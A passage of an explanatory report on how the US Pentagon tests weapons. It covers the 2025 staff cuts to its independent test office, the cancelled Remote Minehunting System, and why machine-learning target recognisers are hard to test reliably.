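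Some delays came from habit. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers had historically not shared their findings until the final report was signed, so engineers had to wait for the report before fixing the faults testers had found.

GAO made 13 recommendations for changing these policies. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, but GAO stood by all 13. By 12 August 2026 neither the Pentagon nor the services had addressed any of them, according to a letter from two lawmakers published by the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026). Hegseth's November 2025 overhaul may yet bring some of the changes, but GAO did not assess it because it came several months after GAO had sent the Pentagon its draft.

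Earlier testing would address the critics' best objection, but it requires testers who have time to join a programme before there is anything to test, and the 2025 cuts made that harder.

### The cuts of 2025

In his memorandum, Hegseth ordered the test office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. He cut civilian posts, abolished all but one of the senior executive positions and ended contractor support within seven days. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year. He chose Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to run the office and oversee the changes, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*.

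Officials who spoke to CNN disputed that the office was redundant, saying that no other body independently audits equipment across all the services. They added that the office cannot legally stop a programme when it finds problems.

*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) also cites unnamed sources who said the cuts were at least partly triggered by the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield for the United States. The Pentagon told CNN that the decision had nothing to do with Golden Dome. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

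GAO published the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these areas | 89 | 30 | 45 |

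The office had regained 15 posts by January 2026, mostly in space and cyber. Land warfare had lost 15 posts and regained only one. The May figures add up to 89 posts, 37 short of 126. Those 37 may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, one for networks, space and missile defence and the other for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

Press reports often described a smaller cut than GAO did. Particle.news' *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's weapons-testing watchdog*, a summary of news coverage, puts the cut at 52 per cent, from 94 employees to 45 (30 civilians and 15 military personnel). GAO's figures, which show a 76 per cent cut from 126 to 30, exclude military personnel and include vacant posts. According to Breaking Defense, only 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time.

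These differences explain most of the gap between the percentages, but not why the starting count of 94, which includes military staff, is lower than the starting count of 106 civilians. Some employees may have left between the two counts, or the sources may have defined the staff differently. GAO's total for January 2026 also happens to be 45, but all of those posts are civilian.

### What happened to oversight

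Before the cuts, the office had about two programmes on its oversight list for each authorised civilian post. Although the list later shrank by a third, to 173 programmes, the ratio rose to almost six with 30 posts, or nearly four with 45. This is a crude measure of workload, because the posts include administrative staff and some programmes take far more work than others.

The action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that the cuts had left them with more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. The officers know their own workload best, though they also have an interest in getting more colleagues. GAO accepted that the cuts limited how many programmes the office could oversee and how closely.

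Decisions that accompanied the staff cuts caused other problems. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, manages the Pentagon's raw test data under contract. When work on a support contract stopped, the action officers struggled to access the data for about two months, just as many of them were taking over programmes from departed colleagues. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified tests.

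Losing the senior executives may have reduced the office's influence. They ranked roughly with two-star generals, which put them on more equal terms with the officers who run weapons programmes. Action officers replaced them and took on the deputies' work in addition to their own. The current director told GAO that the office was converting the action officer positions into senior supervisory posts, though at a lower grade than the executives had held.

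The reorganisation had some benefits. GAO found that it had streamlined some of the office's processes. The office also created the post of technical director and brought space and strategic weapons together in one area.

The oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, and the staff cuts explain at most part of that fall. Programmes that had finished testing, ended or merged would probably have left the list without the cuts. A shortage of staff could have influenced the office's decisions that it no longer needed to oversee other programmes.

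POGO counts only the programmes whose operational tests the office oversees, and reports a fall from 251 to 152. One of those removed was the Next Generation Squad Weapon, which includes the Army's new XM7 rifle. The office, which was created partly because of the M16's failures, kept oversight of the programme's live-fire testing, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. The Army can still run operational tests of the rifle, but the office no longer checks them.

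The office oversees few middle-tier programmes, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to the cuts. In February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, even though Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Before the cuts, the office had not reviewed the test strategies of more than half of these programmes. The law does not explicitly list the middle tier among the programmes the office must oversee, and action officers worried that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

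It is too early to say whether less oversight has made weapons arrive sooner. Most weapons now in development started years before the cuts, and GAO expects the 12-year average to rise, according to Army Times' report on its 2026 review of major programmes, *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). The harm from the cuts could take just as long to appear, because the "undocumented" shortfalls GAO warned of may stay hidden until a weapon is in combat.

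### Congress and the missing reports

Congress responded to the cuts with section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. According to the lawmakers' letter, it requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties, including money for contracts with federally funded research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. The parts of the section that the letter quotes don't set a minimum number of staff, so the department can argue about how much is enough. The administration has since proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft.

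In the statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations act, Congress also gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office had not done so by May 2026. GAO made no formal recommendations in its June report, but suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programmes, whether the Director has enough authority over staffing, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data.

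The Senate confirmed Amy Henninger as the office's permanent director in December 2025, in a 53–43 vote on a list of nominees (Breaking Defense, *Senate confirms Coast Guard's new top admiral, other key DoD officials*, 2025). DOT&E's *Directors, Past & Present* dates her term from 23 March 2026. At her hearing, she had promised to press for speed and automation without sacrificing live testing (Defense One, *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants*, 2025). She told senators that troops "do not need perfection" but do need to know where their equipment works and where it doesn't (Henninger, *Opening Statement*).

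On 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. Henninger ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which summarises a Bloomberg story. Readers now need a Common Access Card, an identity card for military personnel, government employees and some contractors, to open the reports. The Pentagon's reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences.

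This concern is reasonable in principle, because facts that are harmless separately can be revealing together, and AI makes them much quicker to collect. But it is a weak reason for hiding old editions, which any interested government could have copied years ago. POGO found that the files were still on the public site on 17 August for anyone who knew their addresses. The argument would be stronger for future reports, though the office already keeps its most sensitive findings in classified reports.

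The removal also appears to conflict with the law. The lawmakers' letter relies on the Director's duty to produce an unrestricted version of the report, but that duty concerns what Congress receives. POGO cites a second statute, which requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must by law send to Congress. That statute is the more direct obstacle to limiting the annual report to people with an access card.

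The Pentagon did something similar after the attacks of September 2001, when it kept the reports off its public website, although the public could still get printed copies. Tom Christie, the test office's director from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking had been "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He wanted the reports back online.

Another source of information on weapons has become harder to get. In July 2026 the Pentagon told GAO that GAO's entire annual report on the F-35 was controlled unclassified information, which kept it from the public. GAO said that in two decades of F-35 reports, this had not happened to any of its acquisition reviews, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026).

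Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent the letter on 12 August. They urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts, restore the reports and keep publishing new ones. They also asked 26 questions, including what analysis had produced the $300 million savings estimate and to what extent the staff cuts had caused the oversight list to shrink, and requested answers by 26 August. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an article on the letter published five days after that deadline, mentions neither a reply nor a restoration of the reports.

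The fiscal 2026 edition will be the first to cover a full year after the cuts. When Responsible Statecraft asked whether future reports would be available only on the restricted site, a Pentagon official did not clarify.

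## What have tests of uncrewed and autonomous systems found so far?

The public evidence is thin. Testers have reported many faults in the machinery and radio links of uncrewed vehicles, but very little about how well the vehicles make decisions. The fullest account is of the Remote Minehunting System, which the Navy cancelled in 2016 after about two decades of work. In its more recent entries on an uncrewed tanker aircraft, a family of small drones and a drone boat, DOT&E does not judge whether the systems are effective or mention any test of a component that learned its behaviour from data.

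### The Remote Minehunting System

The Navy started the programme in 1993 so that ships could look for sea mines from a safe distance. Lockheed Martin built the vehicle, a diesel-powered craft that ran mostly under water and towed a Raytheon sonar. Sailors launched it from a Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship, and hauled it back aboard after the search.

The vehicle could search an area beyond the horizon by itself, but after each trip sailors had to take out a hard drive, go through the sonar data and mark anything that looked like a mine. If a suspicious object lay on the seabed, the vehicle had to go back and examine it with an optical sensor, which it could do only within direct radio range of the ship.

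The Remote Minehunting System broke down too often to meet its reliability and availability requirements in a 2007 operational test, which the Navy aborted. In 2010 the programme went through a review under the Nunn-McCurdy law, which applies to programmes whose costs have grown far beyond plan. The Navy then began a three-phase effort to fix the causes of failure. The requirement was an average of 75 hours between failures serious enough to end a mission, according to Defense Daily's *No Second Batch of LRIP for Lockheed's Remote Minehunting System*. By June 2013 the Navy put the vehicle's average at 213.7 hours and declared the third phase unnecessary.

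After more tests that autumn, the Navy calculated an average of 192.5 operating hours per failure. DOT&E calculated 31.3 from the same tests. The Navy had counted time that sailors spent analysing data after a mission, when the vehicle was out of the water and not running. It had also missed several failures that stopped missions. DOT&E's count was lenient in one respect, because it covered only failures that needed repair facilities beyond the ship's own.

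Small decisions about which hours and failures to count can greatly change the result. A vehicle that spends 120 hours in the water and fails four times averages 30 hours between failures. If the testers add 80 hours of data analysis and decide that three of the failures don't count, the average becomes 200 hours.

If failures occur at a constant average rate, a vehicle that averages 192.5 hours between failures has an 88 per cent chance of running for 24 hours without one, compared with 46 per cent for a vehicle that averages 31.3 hours.

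The estimates for successive versions of the vehicle were as follows:

| Version | Period | Navy's estimate (hours) | DOT&E's estimate (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Around 2010 | 44.4 | 21.8 |
| 4.2 | Autumn 2013 | 192.5 | 31.3 |
| 6.0 | Up to August 2015 | 39 | 22.7 |

The Navy's last estimate was lower than its first, made five years earlier. DOT&E's figures also changed as data came in. In its fiscal 2014 entry, DOT&E gave version 6.0 an early estimate of 34.6 hours, which was still less than half the requirement.

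By the end of August 2015, version 6.0 had failed 25 times in 568 hours. A vehicle that just met the requirement would have failed about eight times. DOT&E's 80 per cent confidence interval for the true average time between failures ran from 17.4 to 30.1 hours, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation for the extra failures.

### Five months at sea

Most of those failures came in a technical evaluation, a developmental test meant to show that the system was ready for its operational test. It ran from April to August 2015 aboard the USS Independence. The crew launched vehicles 24 times and recovered them 18 times. The other six times, a support boat had to tow the vehicle to port. In a war, the boat's crew might have had to tow it near a minefield.

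Four vehicles together completed about five hours of minehunting a week, less than a tenth of the pace in the Navy's plans. Maintenance staff from shore worked more than 4,000 hours, including preparations for the test, to support about 108 hours of minehunting. During one launch, the radio link failed and the crew could neither finish the launch nor bring the vehicle back inside, so the ship returned to port with the vehicle hanging from the crane.

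Some of the problems would have been hard to find on shore. The vehicle moved erratically in the ship's wake, which had damaged both the vehicle and the launching gear in earlier tests. The Navy also disclosed that year that the sonar trailed off to one side of the vehicle instead of directly behind it. The cable therefore swept through the water like minesweeping gear and was more likely to snag a tethered mine.

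The closest thing to a finding about automated judgement concerned the software that sorted the sonar contacts. It was supposed to recognise when multiple contacts were the same mine, but several times it did not, and the ship made further attack runs against mines it had already destroyed. Another method compared repeated passes over the same area to rule out false contacts. It worked well enough in some conditions but not in others, and the extra passes took time the Navy's plans had not allowed for.

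The trial was also easier than a real mission in at least one way. In a real mission, the short radio range would often have forced the ship to follow the vehicle along a shipping lane, after first clearing mines from its own path. The Navy did not require this in the trial. DOT&E estimated that the requirement would have nearly tripled the time needed to clear the test field.

### Why the Navy cancelled it

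In August 2015 the Navy still planned to restart production the next year and order two more development vehicles at about $31 million each, according to Defense News' *Official* (2015). The Navy accepted that the existing vehicles failed too often but argued that the system could still do its job. DOT&E disagreed, warning that without a fundamental change, further development was unlikely to produce an effective and suitable system.

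That month, John McCain and Jack Reed, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to express concern about the failures. The Navy commissioned an independent review and cancelled the programme in early 2016. Lockheed Martin maintained that its vehicle was still the most advanced for the Navy's minehunting needs, according to USNI News' *Navy Will Not Buy More RMMVs, Will Pursue System of Systems Approach* (2016). At first, the Navy still meant to overhaul some existing vehicles and put them into service. By that December, it planned instead to use three of them for sonar tests, data collection and user trials.

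According to DOT&E, the Navy concluded after the review that measurements from tests on shore had given it "a false sense" of the vehicle's maturity. That can only be part of the explanation, because a strict count of failures in the shore tests had already shown that the vehicle was unreliable. By DOT&E's count, it averaged about 23 hours between failures in shore-based tests in early 2015 and about 18 hours in the trial at sea. Both figures were far below the requirement, and their confidence intervals overlap.

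The system never completed an initial operational test. The evidence that ended the programme came from the Navy's own developmental tests, and DOT&E recalculated the results. This is encouraging for the Pentagon's plan to merge developmental and operational testing, but only if independent analysts can see the raw data on hours and failures. DOT&E could not have found the mistake if it had received only the Navy's average.

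The programme might have ended even without DOT&E, because the Navy's own final estimate of 39 hours was also well short of 75. But by then DOT&E had been disputing the Navy's figures for some time, and the Navy had used its high 2013 estimate to justify skipping a third of the repair effort.

### What the recent reports cover

Judging by the titles, the fiscal 2024 report has five entries on uncrewed vehicles and the fiscal 2025 report has three. Two of the fiscal 2024 entries cover the Triton and the Fire Scout, reconnaissance aircraft that crews supervise from a control station, so they have little bearing on weapons that choose targets. The other three fiscal 2024 entries are more relevant. The table compares the autonomy that DOT&E describes with what testers tried.

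| System | Intended autonomy | What testers tried |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-25 tanker aircraft | Flight under a pilot at a console | Nothing yet in an adequate operational assessment |
| Air-launched effects (small drones) | Swarms that share out tasks among themselves | Launch, new orders in flight, automatic landing |
| Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (drone boat) | Travel to a patrol area, avoiding other vessels | Both, with five prototypes |

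The MQ-25 is an uncrewed, carrier-based Navy aircraft that will refuel fighters. The Navy originally planned an operational assessment, an early trial that includes flights from a carrier, before deciding on production. When deliveries ran late, it decided in 2022 to rely instead on flights made between 2019 and 2021 by a prototype that Boeing owned, operated and paid for. DOT&E's *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* explains why DOT&E considered these flights inadequate. The prototype had a different internal structure, fuel system and communications from the planned aircraft, and Boeing controlled it from its own ground station instead of the Navy's. DOT&E had not watched the flights, and nobody had intended them as an operational assessment.

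The Navy received its first proper MQ-25 test aircraft in May 2025. DOT&E approved the overall test plan that November, but it had not approved a plan for any operational test and had too little data to judge the aircraft's effectiveness, suitability or survivability. The Navy still planned to decide on production in fiscal 2026. Even a full trial of the MQ-25 would provide limited evidence about autonomous weapons, because the aircraft's main purpose is to carry fuel.

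The Army's air-launched effects, small drones that a helicopter releases ahead of it to find enemy air defences or act as decoys, are much closer to autonomous weapons. DOT&E's *Future Unmanned Aircraft System* entry for fiscal 2024 describes drones that can operate as a swarm, attack a problem from several directions and redistribute tasks when one of them is lost, without direct human intervention.

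Nobody had demonstrated most of this in an operational trial. The Army cancelled a demonstration planned for summer 2024 because of unspecified problems with the system, and rescheduled it for summer 2026. In September 2024 the vendors led a flight test in which a drone launched from a helicopter, accepted new orders and landed automatically. Accepting an operator's new orders is different from a swarm reassigning its own tasks. DOT&E had not approved a test strategy and gave no assessment. The two payloads in the programme were a decoy and a sensor, so the test could not have shown how well the drones choose targets to destroy.

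The Army also put these drones through intense developmental testing of autonomy at long range in 2023 and 2024, ahead of a trial with users, according to *U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground supports milestone user test of launched effects*, a news item from DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service. The item describes the drones as "wolfpacks" that cooperate semi-autonomously. An Army news item is reasonable evidence that a test took place, but weak evidence of how well the drones did.

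The Marine Corps' trial of the Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel is the best public example of a test that included both autonomy and weapons. The vessel was a drone boat that could carry loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. In fiscal 2023 the Marines tried out five prototypes. DOT&E's *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)* reports that the boat could direct itself to a patrol area and fire munitions at simulated targets at sea. It also manoeuvred safely by itself in various encounters with another vessel.

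This is a favourable result, but the trial was not meant to establish whether the boat was effective, and it collected no data on cyberattack. The munitions were for use against "designated" targets, so the boat's autonomy lay mainly in navigation. The number of encounters also matters, because a boat that mishandled one in ten would still get through 20 in a row without a mistake about 12 per cent of the time.

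The more detailed findings are in a classified report from May 2024. By then the Marine Corps had ordered an end to the rapid prototyping programme. It intends to restart development under the traditional route in 2027, with more emphasis on sensors. DOT&E took the boat off its oversight list in March 2024 and expects to put it back when the programme resumes.

DOT&E reports no evaluation of a learned component in any of these three cases. Some of the systems may contain one, for example to recognise other vessels, but the public entries do not describe how it performed or what data it was trained on.

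### Programmes with no public evaluation

DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) and its successor have no separate entries for three of the best-known American efforts. One is the collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters. Another is Replicator, a Pentagon initiative begun in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones quickly. The third is the loitering munition, which appears only as part of the Marines' drone boat.

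These systems may still have been tested, since the services and manufacturers run their own trials and DOT&E may have findings that it can't publish. Some programmes may be too small to be on its oversight list, or may use the middle tier, where DOT&E's coverage is patchy. Whatever the reason, outsiders can look up how long a minehunting vehicle ran between breakdowns in 2015, but not how often a current loitering munition attacks the wrong object.

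In fiscal 2024, DOT&E worked with developers of autonomous vessels on test methods and the facilities they would need. DOT&E says it completed a report the next year for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. Better methods should eventually produce better evidence, but evaluating a particular weapon still requires results from tests of that weapon.

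### Trials by the services and the makers

Most of what the public hears about newer systems comes from trials outside the formal test process. The Navy's Overlord ships are large vessels that can sail without a crew, but they carried safety staff during tests. These staff disabled the ships 13 times during testing in the Pacific, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy*. Captain Scot Searles, who managed the Navy's uncrewed maritime programmes, was nevertheless optimistic about how the tests were going and how much the ships could improve.

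The significance of the 13 interventions depends on how far the ships had sailed and what would have happened without them. A cautious sailor might intervene when the ship was about to turn safely by itself. Interventions are still useful data, because they are much more common than collisions and testers can count them without wrecking a ship. Their number should fall as the software improves, but it could also fall because the safety staff become more tolerant.

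In 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, tested attack drones near Fairbanks, Alaska, while jammers interfered with their signals. ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* describes the trial as a lesson in the pitfalls of fielding American drones. One of them, AV's Red Dragon, is a one-way attack drone that navigates without relying on satellites. Another, Dragoon's, began as a small project for the Pentagon's research agency. A third firm had already met the testing requirements in its contract, and a fourth had not started because a Russian attack had destroyed its factory.

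Meeting the requirements in a contract is different from passing an operational test, as the Sergeant York gun showed. In a company trial, the maker's engineers, rather than ordinary troops, may fly the drone, restart it when it freezes and change its software overnight. This is a sensible way to develop a drone, but the results show only how it performs with its engineers' help.

Makers can reasonably reply that the purpose of such trials is to fail early. Engineers lose a drone in a crash in Alaska, but they learn from it. A company that never crashed anything would probably be testing too gently. GAO makes a similar argument for short test cycles. Treating a failed prototype flight like a failed operational test would therefore be unfair, and would penalise the companies that are most open about their failures.

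But this defence only works if failures are counted honestly and a more demanding test follows before the weapon reaches troops. The minehunting programme spent years testing, failing and repairing, as advocates of early failure recommend, and the Navy still convinced itself that the vehicle was several times more reliable than it was. Successful early trials need the same caution. The Navy tried to use Boeing's prototype flights to support a production decision, although they had begun as the company's own development work.

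### Too few suitable ranges

Even a service that wants to test an autonomous weapon realistically may have trouble finding somewhere to do it. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, calls for more open-air range space and better links between ranges, partly because of uncrewed systems. American and enemy weapons now need far more airspace than the ranges have, and getting more requires agreement with the civil aviation authorities.

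For uncrewed systems, DOT&E wants test sites where several systems can operate together safely, with radio frequencies set aside for them and instruments that record their effect on the mission. It also wants regularly updated stand-ins for enemy systems. A service may now have to assemble much of this for each trial, which is expensive for a cheap drone whose software changes every few weeks.

A lot of the space on a test range is needed for safety. If a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour stopped responding to commands and took ten minutes to bring down, it could travel 33 kilometres, so the range would need that much empty land in every direction. Testers could make the trial safer by fitting a device that destroys the drone on command, or by limiting where its software lets it fly. But limiting where it flies would also prevent them from seeing what the weapon does when its flight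 is unrestricted.

Realistic opposition is also scarce in these tests. DOT&E wants more radio emitters and jammers to reproduce a battlefield crowded with radio signals, where a drone might lose both its satellite navigation and its link to its operator. The Navy also needs approved stand-ins for swarms of enemy drones. Without them, it can't properly test its ship-defense lasers against a swarm or find out how an autonomous weapon would behave in one.

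DOT&E also wants better simulated ranges for autonomous systems and more staff who understand software integration and data analysis. It says these skills are necessary to measure the performance and risk of systems that use AI. It plans to study which kinds of expertise are missing after recent cuts to the testing workforce.

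## Why are learning-enabled weapons harder to test than other software?

Learning-enabled weapons are harder to test mainly because nobody wrote the rules they follow. With ordinary software, engineers can often read the code and work out how it will behave in cases they didn't test. A trained model may have hundreds of millions of numerical settings with no obvious meaning, so a good result in one case is weaker evidence of how it will behave in another.

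### No complete description of correct behaviour

Testers can identify an error only if they know the correct output. They could calculate that the Patriot's clock should read 360,000 seconds after 100 hours. But no formula defines a tank, so engineers train the model on thousands of labelled pictures, which take the place of a specification. The pictures may not settle whether a burnt-out tank counts, or one whose crew is trying to surrender.

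Written requirements for autonomous behaviour have similar gaps. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything. A requirement that the arm grasp the tool but touch no objects contradicts itself. If engineers list the objects to avoid, they will leave some out. If they keep the requirement general, testers can't tell a pass from a failure.

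Scoring a model's output on even a single picture takes judgement. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, found that some models scored poorly on military vehicles because the boxes they drew left out the gun barrel, which the official answer included. That omission would hardly matter to a soldier who only needs to know that there is a tank behind the trees.

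### Too many situations to try

Weather, terrain, background, enemy action and the number of friendly units nearby can all affect how an autonomous weapon behaves. The Department of Defense estimates that the possible combinations of these conditions could easily run to billions or trillions. Ten conditions with ten settings each make ten billion combinations, and a team completing 20 trials a day would need more than a million years to test them all.

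Testers can't try a weapon in every condition. With older weapons, they assume that similar conditions give similar results, so a howitzer that is accurate at 10 and 12 kilometres should be accurate at 11. This assumption is less safe for a trained model. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different output, and that failures may be scattered throughout the normal operating range instead of at its edges. Aircraft also change behaviour abruptly near the speed of sound, but engineers know where to expect it. For most trained models, no theory predicts where such changes will occur.

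### What a clean run of trials proves

Suppose the imaginary anti-drone vehicle now has a trained recogniser, and testers fly friendly drones past it to see whether it fires at any. If the chance of a mistake on each pass is *p*, the chance of *n* passes without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

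bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the trials can't show that. After 59 clean passes, testers can't rule out a mistake on one pass in 20. At that rate, a unit that sees 1,000 friendly drones a month would shoot down about 50 of them. In 2003, Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, and testers would need about 60,000 clean passes to show that the new vehicle does better. A single failure in 59 trials raises the bound to about 8 per cent, and testers would need 93 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 5 per cent.

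The same arithmetic applies to a rifle, but it matters more for a trained model because testers have less evidence, such as readable code or the laws of physics, to supplement the count.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the chance of failure in another. Suppose the testers fly 60 passes, ten on each of six days. If the light on a given day decides whether the recogniser works, all ten passes that day will succeed or fail together. The testers then effectively have six trials, and a clean record gives a bound of 39 per cent instead of 5. Real trials usually fall between these extremes. Inexpensive repeat passes with the same drone over the same hill add little evidence.

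Test results from one environment do not carry over to another. Suppose a vehicle passes all 299 of its trials in a desert, which puts its failure rate there below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. It is then used in a war where four-fifths of encounters happen in desert and a fifth in forest. The trials put no limit on the failure rate in forest, so for all they show it could be 100 per cent. The upper bound for the whole war is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 21 per cent. Nobody expects the vehicle to fail every time in forest, but the reason for expecting better has to come from outside the desert trials.

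Updating a weapon's model weakens or voids earlier test results, because the trials tested the old model. If the change is small, the old results are still some evidence, and testers can replay recorded sensor data to look for differences. After a large change, they may have to start again. Repeated attempts can also mislead. Suppose a recogniser fails 5 per cent of the time, and each retraining changes which mistakes it makes but not how often it makes them. It has a 36 per cent chance of completing 20 trials without a failure. If the programme retrains it and repeats the 20-trial test after each failed attempt, the chance of passing within five attempts is 89 per cent, even though the weapon has not improved.

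### Getting more from few trials

Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by choosing the conditions carefully. Suppose they want to know whether six factors affect the recogniser: time of day, background, weather, distance, viewing angle and camouflage. With two settings for each, there are 64 combinations. If they have 16 trials and change one factor at a time from a standard case, they can try each of the seven cases about twice, so they must judge each factor by comparing about two trials with two others.

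In a designed experiment, testers choose 16 of the 64 combinations so that each setting appears in eight trials and is balanced against all the others. They can then compare the eight trials with camouflage to the eight without it, and reuse the same 16 trials for each of the other five comparisons.

With only 16 combinations, some joint effects look identical in the data. If the recogniser fails only when a camouflaged vehicle appears at dusk, the results may fit a problem with fog at long range equally well, and telling the two apart takes more trials. The design also doesn't help much with rare failures, because 16 trials without a failure still give an upper bound of 17 per cent on the failure rate.

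Designed experiments also depend on results changing smoothly between the cases tested. The Department of Defense warns that such experiments therefore tend to make systems with trained models look more predictable than they are, and to miss their worst behaviour. It recommends a separate search for bad cases, in which testers use each result to help choose the next test. The department's later guidebook on autonomy is more favourable to statistical test design, but the two positions are compatible. A designed experiment measures usual performance and shows which conditions affect it. A search can find a dangerous failure that the experiment missed, but it doesn't show how often that failure would occur in combat.

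### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Older weapons have a similar problem, as the Patriot did when crews left it running for days. But the change that affects a trained model may be one that no engineer would think relevant, such as different ground behind the target.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how well a network recognises vehicles in scenes it was not trained on, using radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle from a public dataset, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025). Shaya trained the network on 19,584 images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on 77,791 images from a factory, a town and woodland. The network identified the vehicle type correctly in 96.8 per cent of images it had not seen from the two training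 scenes, but in only 22.8 per cent of images from the new scenes, compared with 2.5 per cent for random guessing.

Shaya then blanked out the vehicles and trained a network on the backgrounds alone. It identified the missing vehicle correctly 75.6 per cent of the time in familiar scenes, compared with 6.9 per cent in new ones, so it had learned to link vehicles with their surroundings. When Shaya showed a network only the vehicles, accuracy in the new scenes rose from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent. The background therefore accounts for only a small part of the original network's drop in accuracy.

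Networks can also use the background to classify images in a standard radar set of ten military vehicles. They score about 99 per cent on the full images, and Shaya's network still scored 73 per cent with the vehicles blanked out. If the training images came from the same range as the trial, a recogniser could pass by recognising the range instead of the vehicles.

Other researchers have changed the camouflage, the camera and the weather:

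- Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They tested it on seven of those types, using 190 plain photographs and 303 that showed real foliage, netting or special camouflage material.
- Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained drone detectors on thermal video of a harbour and tested them on video of a university campus. Two cameras had filmed at both places, so the researchers could compare a detector trained on the test camera's own video with one trained on the other camera's. They also compared drones that stood out from their background with drones at a similar temperature to it.
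- *WiSE-OD* (2025) covers infrared detectors on images with simulated snow, noise and blur.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | Detection score (0–100) | 86.6 | 56.8 |
| Different thermal camera | Detection score (0–100) | 69.0 | 45.9 |
| Drone about as warm as its background | Share of drones missed | 37.7% | 65.3% |
| Simulated snow | Detection score (0–100) | 82 | 14 |

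The detection scores combine missed targets with false alarms, so they are not percentages of targets found. They also come from different tasks, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. The snow result is for one version of one detector, and artificial snow may be harsher than real snow.

The camera result shows how hard it is to guess which changes will matter. A detector trained on the first camera lost 23 points on the second, but one trained on the second lost only about one point on the first. Location also matters. One of the drone detectors missed 12 per cent of drones over water and 68 per cent in urban areas, so a trial at a coastal range would have greatly overstated how well it would work in a city.

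More varied training images help. Stein and colleagues used an image generator to paint camouflage onto their training photographs, which raised the score on real camouflage from 56.8 to 69.9. Even covering parts of the photographs with black bars raised it to 62.6. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, 2026) found that artificial infrared images improved vehicle detection, but less than real images from the new setting did. Both image-generation methods require somebody to know roughly what the new conditions will look like.

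These were research models, and most had far less training data than a large weapons programme could collect, so a fielded weapon might lose less performance. The military vehicles in the camouflage test were mostly close to the camera and easy to see, which makes the result more worrying. Most of the detector's errors came from confusing similar vehicles rather than failing to find them.

### Enemies who look for mistakes

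The failure-rate bound treats the cases a weapon meets as random draws, but an enemy won't choose them at random. Suppose one paint pattern in 10,000 hides a vehicle from a recogniser. Testers who try 299 random patterns have about a 3 per cent chance of finding one that does. An enemy with a similar recogniser can try thousands of patterns on a computer and paint the best one on every vehicle it owns, so that the weapon usually meets a pattern that random testing would probably have missed.

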